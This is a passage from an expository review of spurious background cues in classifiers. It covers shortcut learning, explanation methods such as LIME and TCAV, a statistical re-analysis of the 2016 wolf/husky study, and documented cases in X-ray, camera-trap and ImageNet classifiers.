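# Spurious background cues in image and text classifiers: what explanations reveal and whether people act on them

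## What a spurious cue is, how a classifier comes to use it, and what an explanation shows

In machine learning, a spurious cue is an input feature that goes with the right answer in a classifier's training data but not in the conditions where the classifier is meant to be used. The usual example is snow behind wolves. If most of the wolf photographs in the training data have snow in them, a classifier can learn to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, and it will fail on a wolf in summer. Researchers also call such cues shortcuts or artifacts. Another name, "Clever Hans" behaviour, comes from a horse that appeared to understand questions but was responding to the faces of the people who asked them, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

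A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a forum post, to one of a fixed list of classes. To build one, developers collect examples (the training data), attach the right class to each (its label), and run an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They keep other labelled examples out of training and later measure the share of these that the classifier gets right. This share is the held-out accuracy, and developers use it to detect a classifier that has only memorised its training examples.

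Testing a classifier on held-out examples does not catch a spurious cue, because those examples come from the same source and contain the same cue. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) cites a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated closely with the class in both the training and validation data. A classifier could score well by using the ID number and still be useless for new patients. Exposing such a classifier requires a shifted test, which uses data where the cue no longer correlates with the label.

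Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) give a more exact definition in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. They call a feature an artifact if it correlates with the label in the training distribution but not in an ideal distribution that represents the task people actually want done. A distribution here is a pool of possible examples together with how often each kind turns up. Sampling from the ideal distribution usually costs too much, so they suggest imagining instead that expert annotators carefully label examples from the stream the classifier will face in practice.

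*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which splits the input into a core feature and a spurious one. The spurious feature must carry information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, and no such information in deployment. A background that adds nothing to what can be learned from the animal's shape would not count. Both definitions describe data, and a given classifier may or may not use a cue in the data, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues point out.

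### The intended use decides what is spurious

The definition of a spurious cue has to mention use, because the same cue can be spurious for one task and valid for another. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers, one that identified boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture and one that used the boat's outline. The classifier that depended on water labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". Water is a spurious cue if the task is to name the object, but it is the right evidence if the task is to sort holiday pictures into seaside and inland. In that second task the boat is the doubtful cue, since boats also sit on trailers.

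A ship's wake can also be a useful cue or a spurious one depending on the task, and tasks, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) puts it, are "always defined by humans". Wakes give information about a ship's motion and heading, and people have long used them in maritime monitoring. But *Hull First, Wake Second* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the wake as a shortcut when the task is to detect the vessel itself, because a detector that depends on wakes misses stationary ships and reports ships where there are only waves.

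Some of these correlations exist in the world, and others exist only in the dataset. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water than landbirds do. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such a cue world-induced and contrasts it with a sampling-induced cue, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. More careful data collection can remove the signature, but a larger and more representative sample will still show waterbirds near water more often than landbirds.

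Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation objectionable, and often they do not say. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and coded the reasons given, allowing more than one per paper. In 126 papers (44%) the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, in 104 (36%) that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 (28%) that it does harm, and in 53 (18%) that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers used the statistician's definition, a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang also object that papers which appeal to generalisation rarely specify which data the classifier should generalise to. Their objection is fair and also applies to the definition above, because calling a cue spurious is an incomplete claim until someone has stated the conditions the classifier is intended for.

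Not all use of background is a fault. *When Pigs Fly* (2021) found that people recognised objects, especially small ones, better in their normal surroundings than with no surroundings. When a small object defied gravity, people did slightly worse than with no surroundings. Current vision models also use both the object and its background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) tested 35 of them and found that cutting an object out of its natural scene lowered accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. With the object erased and only the background left, six representative models still named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among a thousand classes.

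Figures like these measure dependence but don't show whether it is a fault. *HullProbe* (2026), a method for measuring how much a ship classifier depends on each part of a vessel, notes this limitation in its own results on natural images. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of spurious backgrounds, offers one workable criterion: reliance becomes harmful when the background alone is enough to trigger the label with no such object in the picture.

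### A worked example: snow and shape

Suppose an image collection has equal numbers of wolves and huskies, with snow behind 95% of the wolves and 5% of the huskies. A classifier can use only two cues, the snow and the animal's shape. Shape indicates the right animal 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the snow.

The best weight for each cue is the natural logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for snow and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for shape. Since the cues' errors are independent and the two animals are equally common, the best possible rule adds 2.94 for snow or subtracts it for no snow, adds 2.20 for a wolf-like shape or subtracts it for a husky-like one, and answers "wolf" if the total is positive. Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the best rule for these data always follows the snow.

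Shape and snow conflict in 14% of the photographs, and snow predicts the correct label in about 68% of those. Shape affects only how confident the classifier is. An animal on snow is a wolf with probability 99.4% if it is wolf-shaped, and still 68% if it is husky-shaped.

| Test photographs | Rule that follows snow | Rule that follows shape |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the same collection | 95% | 90% |
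| Snow equally common behind both animals | 50% | 90% |
| Snow behind 5% of wolves and 95% of huskies | 5% | 90% |

A developer who chooses between the two rules by held-out accuracy will choose the snow rule. That is the correct choice on the available data, and no step of the training has malfunctioned. The overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show where the errors fall: the snow rule misclassifies every wolf off snow and every husky on snow, which together make up one photograph in twenty, and classifies all the others correctly. The definition of a spurious cue requires only that the cue lose its connection with the label. The test in the last row goes further and reverses the connection, which shows most plainly which cue a classifier follows.

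### Why training favours the easy cue

Standard training minimises the average error over all the training examples. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) notes that this objective takes no account of the spurious attribute, so the trained model will prioritise that attribute when it is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn. The labels don't prevent this, because a label of "wolf" does not specify which part of the photograph justifies it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* adds that a large network may memorise the few training examples that break the pattern, rather than stop relying on the spurious attribute. In a collection of 10,000 wolves and huskies, there would be only 500 such examples.

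In the worked example, the best rule follows the snow because the snow predicts the label better than the shape does. If the shape had been right 96% of the time, its weight would have been 3.18 and the best rule would have always followed the shape. Real networks do not switch between cues so neatly, and two terms help explain why. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses "predictivity" for the share of examples in which a cue matches the label (0.95 for the snow, 0.90 for the shape) and "availability" for how easily a model can extract the cue and use it. Predictivity is easy to count, but availability has no agreed measure outside toy problems. Research generally links availability to simplicity, and a white lower half of a picture is a simpler pattern than the position of a wolf's ears.

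*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports a test that separates the effect of predictivity from that of availability. The experimenters varied how well the background predicted the label in training, and compared the resulting image classifiers with the statistically optimal rule for the same data. As the background became more predictive, the classifiers became more accurate on images that fitted the pattern and less accurate on images that broke it, and both changes were much larger than the optimal rule would produce. Predictivity cannot explain the excess, which leaves availability as the explanation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mainly theoretical paper, supports this conclusion. In the real-world datasets it covers, the shortcut was less predictive than the intended feature but more available. A classifier may therefore rely on the snow even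 where the shape is more predictive, and the calculation above, if anything, understates the problem.

### Three families of explanation

Researchers cannot detect the cue from held-out accuracy, and designing a shifted test requires them to suspect it already. They have therefore turned to explanations, which are outputs that describe what a classifier's prediction depended on. Three families of explanation recur in the literature, and the same photograph of a wolf on snow can illustrate all three.

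An attribution scores each part of one input by its contribution to the prediction. For an image, the parts are pixels or patches, and the scores are usually shown as a heatmap. For a text, the parts are words, and the important ones are highlighted. LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, computes these scores by removing parts of the input at random and fitting a small linear model to the classifier's outputs. If a classifier relies on snow, an attribution for the wolf photograph should highlight the ground. But attributions can only show which parts of an input matter. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", whose predictions no selection of patches can explain.

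A concept-based explanation scores how much a prediction depends on an idea that the user has named, such as stripes or snow. In TCAV, the method researchers have tested most often, the user supplies example pictures of the concept, and the method measures how the classifier's output changes as its internal state moves in the direction those pictures share. For the wolf, the score for "snow" might be high. But the user has to think of snow first, so some newer methods try to extract the concepts automatically. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes one for sound recordings. It clearly named the planted cue in three of the four cases where a classifier had learned such a cue.

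A training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced a prediction. An example's influence is roughly how much the prediction would change if that example had counted for more in training. For the wolf photograph, the list might consist of other wolves on snow, which could mean that the classifier depends on the snow or on the wolves. Pezeshkpour and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of this family of methods, because the person has to work out what the listed examples have in common and which common element mattered.

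### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. An explanation can have one property without the other, and this can happen when a classifier relies on a spurious cue. Suppose a classifier depends on snow to recognise wolves. A heatmap centred on the wolf's face would be plausible but unfaithful, and it would reassure people who ought to worry. The faithful heatmap, centred on the snow, would look wrong, so people who rate explanations by how sensible they look will tend to prefer the misleading one.

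Ribeiro and colleagues observe that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful to a model without describing the whole model. They settle for local fidelity, which means that the explanation matches the model's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained. A feature that matters for inputs close to one photograph may not matter across the whole collection.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution can be hard to read. In the worked example, an attribution that split the score for a wolf on snow by the weights of the two cues would accurately give 57% to the snow and 43% to the animal. A viewer would see a heatmap spread over the wolf and the ground, might well find nothing odd in it, and could not tell from it that the animal's shape never determines the label.

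### Trust and reliance

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction, which means believing one output enough to act on it, from trusting a model, which means expecting it to behave reasonably once in use. Under the snow rule, the label "wolf" for a wolf-shaped animal on snow deserves a great deal of trust, at least for photographs from the original source, but the classifier deserves very little if it will be used in summer. Someone who checks ten typical predictions and finds them all correct has learned almost nothing about whether to trust the model.

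Both kinds of trust are attitudes, which researchers measure by asking people. Reliance is behaviour, seen in whether a person follows or overrules the classifier's output, and whether they recommend or reject the classifier. Trust and reliance can differ, because people may express high trust in a system only because it agrees with them, and may have to follow a system they distrust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. They distinguish two basic errors, over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Thirteen of the studies measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance.

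How often people agree with the advice is a poor measure of either, because a person who would have given the same answer unaided has not relied on the advice. For this reason, participants in 20 of the 22 studies first decided alone, then saw the advice, and then could change their answer. This design allows two finer measures, each used in about ten of the studies: how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer against wrong advice. Twenty of the studies also collected ratings such as confidence or trust, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these do not necessarily show whether people rely on the system appropriately.

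Relying less on a classifier is not always better. A person who sees a heatmap highlighting the snow may start rejecting every label. On photographs from the original collection, those labels are right 95% of the time, so the person would lose many correct answers, but where snow is uninformative the person would lose nothing, because the labels are no better than a coin toss. Researchers therefore have to specify the conditions of use before they can count a drop in reliance as a success.

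### Four questions

The word "reliance" has so far referred to people, but a classifier's predictions can also rely on a cue, and an explanation might affect either. The evidence on explanations and spurious cues therefore bears on four questions, which discussions of the subject often run together:

1. Does the explanation show the cue?
2. Do people notice it?
3. Do they then rely less on the classifier?
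4. Does the classifier come to rely less on the cue?

Whether an explanation shows the cue depends only on the explanation and the classifier, so researchers can test it without participants. The most reliable way is to plant a cue in the training data, so that they know what the classifier relies on. Whether a person notices the cue also depends on the person. A faithful heatmap that highlights snow is little help to someone who thinks snow is part of what a picture of a wolf looks like. A person can also notice the snow and carry on as before, perhaps reasoning that wolves do live in cold places. In the wolf and husky study of 2016, most participants who had trusted the classifier stopped trusting it after they saw its explanations. The study measured noticing and stated trust, which are only indirect evidence of what participants would have done with the classifier's output.

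A person's distrust of a classifier does not reduce the classifier's reliance on the cue. To reduce it, someone has to alter the data, remove the feature or train the classifier differently, then check the result with a shifted test. In the snow example, a full repair would raise accuracy from 50% to 90% on photographs where snow is uninformative. It would also lower held-out accuracy from 95% to 90%, so a developer who checked only held-out accuracy would conclude that the repair had made the classifier worse.

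## The wolf and husky study of 2016

In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's. Each time, they asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked.

### How LIME works

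LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method does not look inside the classifier. It only submits inputs and records outputs, so it can explain any classifier. It explains one prediction at a time:

1. It divides the input into parts that can be on or off. In a text the parts are words. In a photograph they are super-pixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels of similar colour.
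2. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts switched off. A word that is off disappears from the text, and a super-pixel that is off turns grey.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model that estimates the classifier's output from the list of parts that are on, using only a few of the parts.
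6. It shows the user those few parts, usually highlighted in the original.

The fit in step 5 minimises a weighted squared loss:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]²

Here x is the original input, and the sum runs over all the altered copies. Each copy is written both as z, the altered photograph or text that goes into the classifier, and as z′, a row of ones and zeros that shows which parts are on. The classifier's probability for the copy is f(z), and the linear model's estimate is g(z′), which adds up one weight for each part that is on. The closeness weight from step 4 is π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. An error on a close copy therefore counts more than the same error on a distant one, which makes the explanation local.

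Ribeiro and colleagues add a penalty for complexity, which rules out any linear model with more than K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so they select parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak weights to zero, and then refit the weights by least squares. They set K to 10 in their demonstration on photographs. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took around ten minutes on the hardware of the time, because the network had to classify every copy.

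As a simplified example, suppose a photograph has only three patches (trees, animal and snow). The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.95 for the whole picture, 0.90 with the animal greyed out, 0.15 with the snow greyed out and 0.10 with both greyed out. Greying out the trees does not change the probability. A constant of 0.10 plus weights of 0.80 for the snow, 0.05 for the animal and 0 for the trees reproduces all of these outputs exactly. If K is 1, the user sees only the snow highlighted.

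### Where LIME can miss a cue

Ribeiro and colleagues give sepia-toned pictures as a case LIME cannot explain. The method fails at step 2, because greying out one patch leaves the tone in all the others. They also warn that a sparse linear model may fit badly if the classifier's behaviour is highly non-linear even close to the input. In that case, the user can at least detect the poor fit from the size of the error on the altered copies.

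The LIME paper describes filling a switched-off patch with grey, but the public software by default fills it with the patch's own average colour, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What does LIME really see in images?* A patch of even snow filled this way stays white, so a classifier that responds to a pale foreground would hardly react, and LIME would give the snow a low score. A user who suspects such a cue should choose a fixed replacement colour, which the software allows.

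The software also switches off each patch with probability one half. Ribeiro and colleagues instead draw the number of patches to keep at random, so some of their copies are nearly complete. For a picture with 72 patches, like the one Garreau and Mardaoui use as an illustration, the default run of 1,000 copies will almost never include one with fewer than a quarter of the patches off. The "local" explanation then describes how the classifier treats half-blanked pictures, which may differ from how it treats intact photographs.

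They showed mathematically that if all copies counted equally, a patch's score would approach the classifier's average output with the patch on minus its average output with the patch off. In the three-patch example, that gives 0.80 for the snow, as before. They also found that, for a detector that responds only when every part of a shape is visible, each patch's score roughly halves with every additional patch the shape is spread over. A cue can therefore look weaker simply because the software divided the picture into smaller patches.

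### A classifier built to fail

Ribeiro and colleagues hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They passed the photographs through Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and took the output of its first max-pooling layer. A layer this early responds to simple properties such as colours and edges, not to whole animals. They then trained a logistic regression on these outputs. A logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

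The experimenters then ran the classifier on 60 more photographs. It predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The experimenters therefore knew which cue the classifier used before they showed anyone an explanation.

Given the words "or a light background", the cue was apparently paleness in the lower part of the picture, usually caused by snow. An explanation that highlights snowy patches correctly locates the cue but doesn't show which property of those patches mattered. A participant who answered "snow" was close enough for the purposes of the experiment, but might not have predicted that the classifier would also label a husky on pale sand as a wolf.

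The 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task requires some familiarity with spurious correlations. Each participant first saw ten predictions without explanations, eight of which were correct. In the other two, the classifier labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf".

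Participants then said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the two animals apart. Next they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three independent evaluators read their reasoning to decide who had identified the snow as a cue.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
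| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 (37%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 (44%) | 25 of 27 (93%) |

Given these totals, at least 7 of the 10 participants who had trusted the classifier must have stopped trusting it, and at least 13 of the 15 who had not named snow must have come to name it. Before the explanations, 17 people did not trust the classifier and only 12 named snow, so at least 5 distrusted it without naming snow. Afterwards, 25 of the 27 participants named snow and 3 trusted the classifier, so at least one person did both.

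*Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME* (van Busschbach, 2023), a bachelor's thesis, later rebuilt the classifier without repeating the experiment with participants. It trained a logistic regression directly on the pixels of 20 photographs with the same bias. The classifier was right on seven of ten test photographs with that bias, so it had learned the snow rule only roughly. LIME marked pale patches in the lower half of photographs of a wolf and of a husky on snow, and marked nothing in a photograph of a husky without snow. These results agree with the original study, but three photographs are only slight evidence. The thesis also found that the explanations depended heavily on the sampling settings. Van Busschbach had to replace the original study's segmentation algorithm because it produced patches of only a few pixels each.

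### How the story changed in retelling

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In the popular version of the story, researchers trained a wolf detector in good faith, were pleased with it, and then discovered that it was detecting snow. HealthExec's *AI biopsy dilemma*, a trade-press article about cancer slides, places the case early in the development of image recognition, with a dataset that happened to show more wolves than huskies in snow. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay on a similar and probably fictional story about tanks, contrasts a 2017 article's description of a neural network that "learned incorrectly" with Ribeiro and colleagues' statement that they "trained this bad classifier intentionally".

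Two of the paper's three authors, Sameer Singh and Guestrin, may have helped spread the story. UCI's *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a University of California, Irvine news report on a talk by Singh, says that a student of his made the classifier in a few hours and that it seemed to work until it turned out to be recognising snow. Guestrin's lecture slides in *AI Ethics* (2022) introduce the example with "Train a neural network to predict wolf v. husky", after a slide on whether test accuracy is enough. The text of the slides does not mention the hand-picked photographs, though Guestrin may have explained them aloud.

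Because the experimenters planted the snow cue, the study is not evidence of how often classifiers pick up such cues by accident. A simple model on top of an unchanged Inception network learned the cue from 20 selected photographs, which made no other pattern easy to learn. The study therefore doesn't show a deep network learning a spurious cue from a large dataset. The paper also gives no held-out accuracy for this classifier, so it is not an example of a faulty classifier that scores well. Planting the cue was still a sound choice for an experiment about people.

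### Could the changes be chance?

Ribeiro and colleagues report no significance test for these changes. Because the same people answered twice, the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the people whose answers changed and compares how many changed in each direction. If showing the explanations made no difference, a person who changed would be as likely to change one way as the other. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the exact form of the test. The p-value is twice the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each person who changed, would land heads no more times than the number of people who changed in the less common direction.

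The test needs the number of people who changed their answer in each direction. The paper gives only totals, but these leave few possibilities. Seven more people stopped trusting the classifier than started, and at most three started, because only three trusted it at the end. By the same reasoning, 13 more people started naming snow than stopped, and at most two stopped. The p-values in the following table are this reference's own calculations from those totals.

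| Answer | Changed in the main direction | Changed in the other direction | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 7 stopped | 0 started | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| Trust | 8 stopped | 1 started | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| Trust | 9 stopped | 2 started | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| Trust | 10 stopped | 3 started | 0.092 | 0.057 |
| Snow | 13 added | 0 dropped | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Snow | 14 added | 1 dropped | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
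| Snow | 15 added | 2 dropped | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The exact p-value therefore lies between about 0.016 and 0.09 for trust, and between about 0.0002 and 0.002 for naming snow. The increase in people who named snow is well beyond chance in every case, but whether the drop in trust meets the conventional threshold of 0.05 depends on answers that the paper does not give. The last column subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, a variant that Fagerland and colleagues recommend because the exact test is too cautious in small samples. The p-value for trust then stays above 0.05 only in the least favourable case.

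The favourable cases are also the more likely ones. The last trust row is true only if three students who distrusted the classifier came to trust it after seeing explanations that highlighted snow, while all ten who had trusted it stopped. One student might do that, but three among 27 trained students would be surprising. The drop in trust is therefore probably real, although it may rest on as few as seven people changing their answers.

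### Other reasons the answers could have changed

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such changes, but it does not show that the explanations caused them, because the second round of questions differed from the first in other ways too. By then, participants had looked at the photographs for longer and had just had to explain how the classifier worked. Being asked the same thing again may also have suggested to them that their first answer had missed something. A control group that saw the ten photographs twice without explanations would have shown how many people notice the snow on a second look.

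Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the study lacked another control, a group given uninformative explanations. Any heatmap might make people more attentive, whether or not it reflects the classifier. They also criticise a different study for always showing the same images first without explanations and then with them, since people learn as they go. This criticism applies equally to the wolf and husky study. Their own larger husky and wolf experiment assigned different people to each condition and included both kinds of comparison group, as did the more recent one in *VisionLogic* (2025).

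Still, a second look is unlikely to account for the whole increase in people who named snow. The participants had already studied ten photographs and answered a direct question about the classifier's method, and 15 had not named snow. At least 13 of those 15 would have had to find it unaided on a second look, a far higher success rate than on the first. The fall in trust is easier to attribute to a second look, because reconsidering alone can increase doubt.

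The two errors also gave participants a strong hint. The presence or absence of snow matched the classifier's answer in all ten photographs, while the true animal matched it in only eight. Participants could find the cue without an explanation by asking what the mislabelled husky had in common with the wolves, and 12 of them named it. The two errors served as a small test under distribution shift, which a developer with only held-out photographs would not have.

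The hint raised the number of people who named snow at the start, which left less room for the explanations to increase it. But it also prepared people to understand the explanations. A heatmap highlighting the snow beneath a mislabelled husky makes sense at once, whereas the same heatmap for a correctly labelled wolf might seem to show an incidental detail. The errors probably also lowered initial trust. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the low starting figure of 10 in 27 to the small number of examples, but two mistakes in ten on a choice between two animals would be enough to cause doubt.

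The classifier was also an extreme case. In the training images, snow appeared behind every wolf and no husky, and the classifier learned a rule that ignored the animal. Snow also fills large, even patches near the bottom of a picture, which suits an explanation made of super-pixels. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes the scenario as very simple, with an obvious bias, and doubts that the result would carry over to classifiers with many classes. This doubt is reasonable, although the same passage wrongly reports that all ten predictions shown to participants were incorrect. A classifier that relied on both the animal and the snow would have produced more ambiguous explanations, and the study provides no evidence about how people would have interpreted them.

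The result also can't be extended to people without training in machine learning. The students knew that a correlation in the training data can fail elsewhere, so once they saw the snow highlighted, they could conclude that the classifier might fail on other images. In a November 2016 talk, Ribeiro and colleagues titled the slide with these results "Did ML experts notice it?" The word "experts" overstates the training of someone who has taken a single graduate course, but the students did have a background in machine learning.

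Finally, participants stated their trust but never had to use the classifier's labels or decide whether to deploy it. They also saw only a bad classifier, so distrust was the right answer, and trust would have fallen in the same way if explanations simply made people suspicious of every classifier. To test whether explanations help people recognize a bad classifier or just make them more suspicious, an experiment must include a classifier that deserves trust, as the same paper's test with a pair of text classifiers did.

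The experiment later became famous, but Ribeiro and colleagues made modest claims for it. They acknowledged that the sample was small and concluded that the experiment demonstrates that explaining individual predictions is useful, both for insight into a classifier and for knowing when and why not to trust it. They also called for further experiments, particularly with machine learning services in real use. The claim about insight is well supported for a cue this plain and participants this well prepared, since nearly everyone who saw the explanations could name what the classifier was using. The claim about trust is plausible, but without a control group, it is unclear how much of the fall in trust was due to the explanations.

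## Spurious cues found in classifiers trained on real data

The experimenters in the wolf and husky study planted the snow cue deliberately. Classifiers trained on standard datasets and hospital records have also learned spurious cues that nobody planted. Explanations first exposed some of these cues. Researchers found others when a classifier failed on test data that differed from its training data, or when they studied the dataset itself.

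### A source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent held-out accuracy on classes such as "horse".

Heatmaps showed which parts of the image each classifier used. They were made with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that divides a classifier's output score among the pixels. The network's heatmaps centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming the picture's source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but barely changed the network's. Pasting the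 tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's label from "car" to "horse".

Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to fail at detecting horses in the real world. This is probably an overstatement, because four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag. On other photographs the classifier responded to a horse with its rider, or to hurdles and other riding equipment.

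The deep network also used a spurious cue to recognise aeroplanes, the padding at the borders of the photographs. It accepts only square pictures, so the software padded each photograph, and around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing this cue, and found it only when they used software to group similar heatmaps.

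### Scanners, markers and other cues in X-rays

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. About 3% of the X-rays showed a fracture. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture higher than a randomly chosen X-ray without one. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

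The same kind of network could identify the scanner from the X-ray perfectly (AUC 1.00) and could often predict whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUC 0.79). Most of these variables were associated with fracture. To check whether the fracture classifier depended on them, the researchers built test sets in which the X-rays without fractures resembled those with fractures in more and more ways.

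| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Balanced by age and sex | 0.76 |
| Balanced by all patient variables, including recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Balanced by patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The classifier did no better than chance on the last test set, which had 411 X-rays. It had apparently learned which patients tend to have fractures and how hospitals handle those patients, but almost nothing about the fractures themselves.

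Some of these variables do predict fractures. Older patients, for example, are at higher risk. Badgeley and colleagues object to their use because a doctor who already knows the patient's age and recent falls, and then adds the classifier's output, counts the same evidence twice. The researchers also ran a balanced test on another group's hip-fracture model, with fewer variables available for matching. The model's AUC stayed at 0.99, so a fracture classifier need not depend on such cues.

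DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the method behind several published COVID-19 detectors. They took 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the label perfectly, which made a spurious cue almost inevitable. On X-rays from Spain, the classifier lost half of its predictive performance.

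This shifted test showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cue. Heatmaps then highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, along with arrows, image borders and other regions outside the lungs. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predictions changed more than when they swapped random patches.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that a test on X-rays from new hospitals can miss a spurious cue. The patient's position in the picture differed between positive and negative X-rays in both the American and the Spanish data, so a classifier that used it could still pass such a test. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

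Researchers can also search a dataset for cues before anyone trains a disease classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If one of them can separate positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that cue. This search found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither cue in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three, BIMCV, also supplied the positive X-rays for a second dataset that DeGrave and colleagues built, and classifiers trained on that dataset also did badly on data from elsewhere. A dataset without these two cues can still contain others, especially once someone combines it with images from another source.

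### Animals in new places and the backgrounds of ImageNet

Camera traps are fixed cameras that photograph any animal that triggers them. Since each camera always shows the same scene, a classifier can learn the scene along with the animals. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a classifier on photographs from ten places in the American Southwest and tested it on new photographs from the same places and from nine others. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals at familiar places and 41.04% at unfamiliar ones.

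The test shows a failure in new surroundings, but lighting, camera type and viewing angle differed between places as well as background. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the background, errors fell to 8.14% in familiar places and 19.56% in new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, although the error rate was still more than twice as high in new places. Background therefore seems to explain part of the failure. The images are still used to test recognition in new regions, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

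Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured the effect of backgrounds more directly. They sorted part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as "bird" and "vehicle". They then cut out each object and pasted it onto a background from another picture of either the same class or a random class. Both versions contain the same pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy measures how much a matching background helps. Classifiers trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points when the backgrounds were random. Those trained only on the nine classes lost 13 to 22, and the researchers could not explain why these classifiers depended more on backgrounds.

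Networks trained on backgrounds with no object chose the right class about 40 to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. In the most quoted result, at least one background made a classifier answer with the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. This is a worst case, found by deliberately searching for the most misleading background, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary photograph would cause an error.

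### Negation, word overlap and dialect in text

Text datasets also contain cues that nobody planted, such as the header words in the forum posts that Ribeiro and colleagues used in another experiment. The best-documented examples come from natural language inference, in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair according to whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Since the label depends on how the two sentences are related, the hypothesis alone should not help to predict it.

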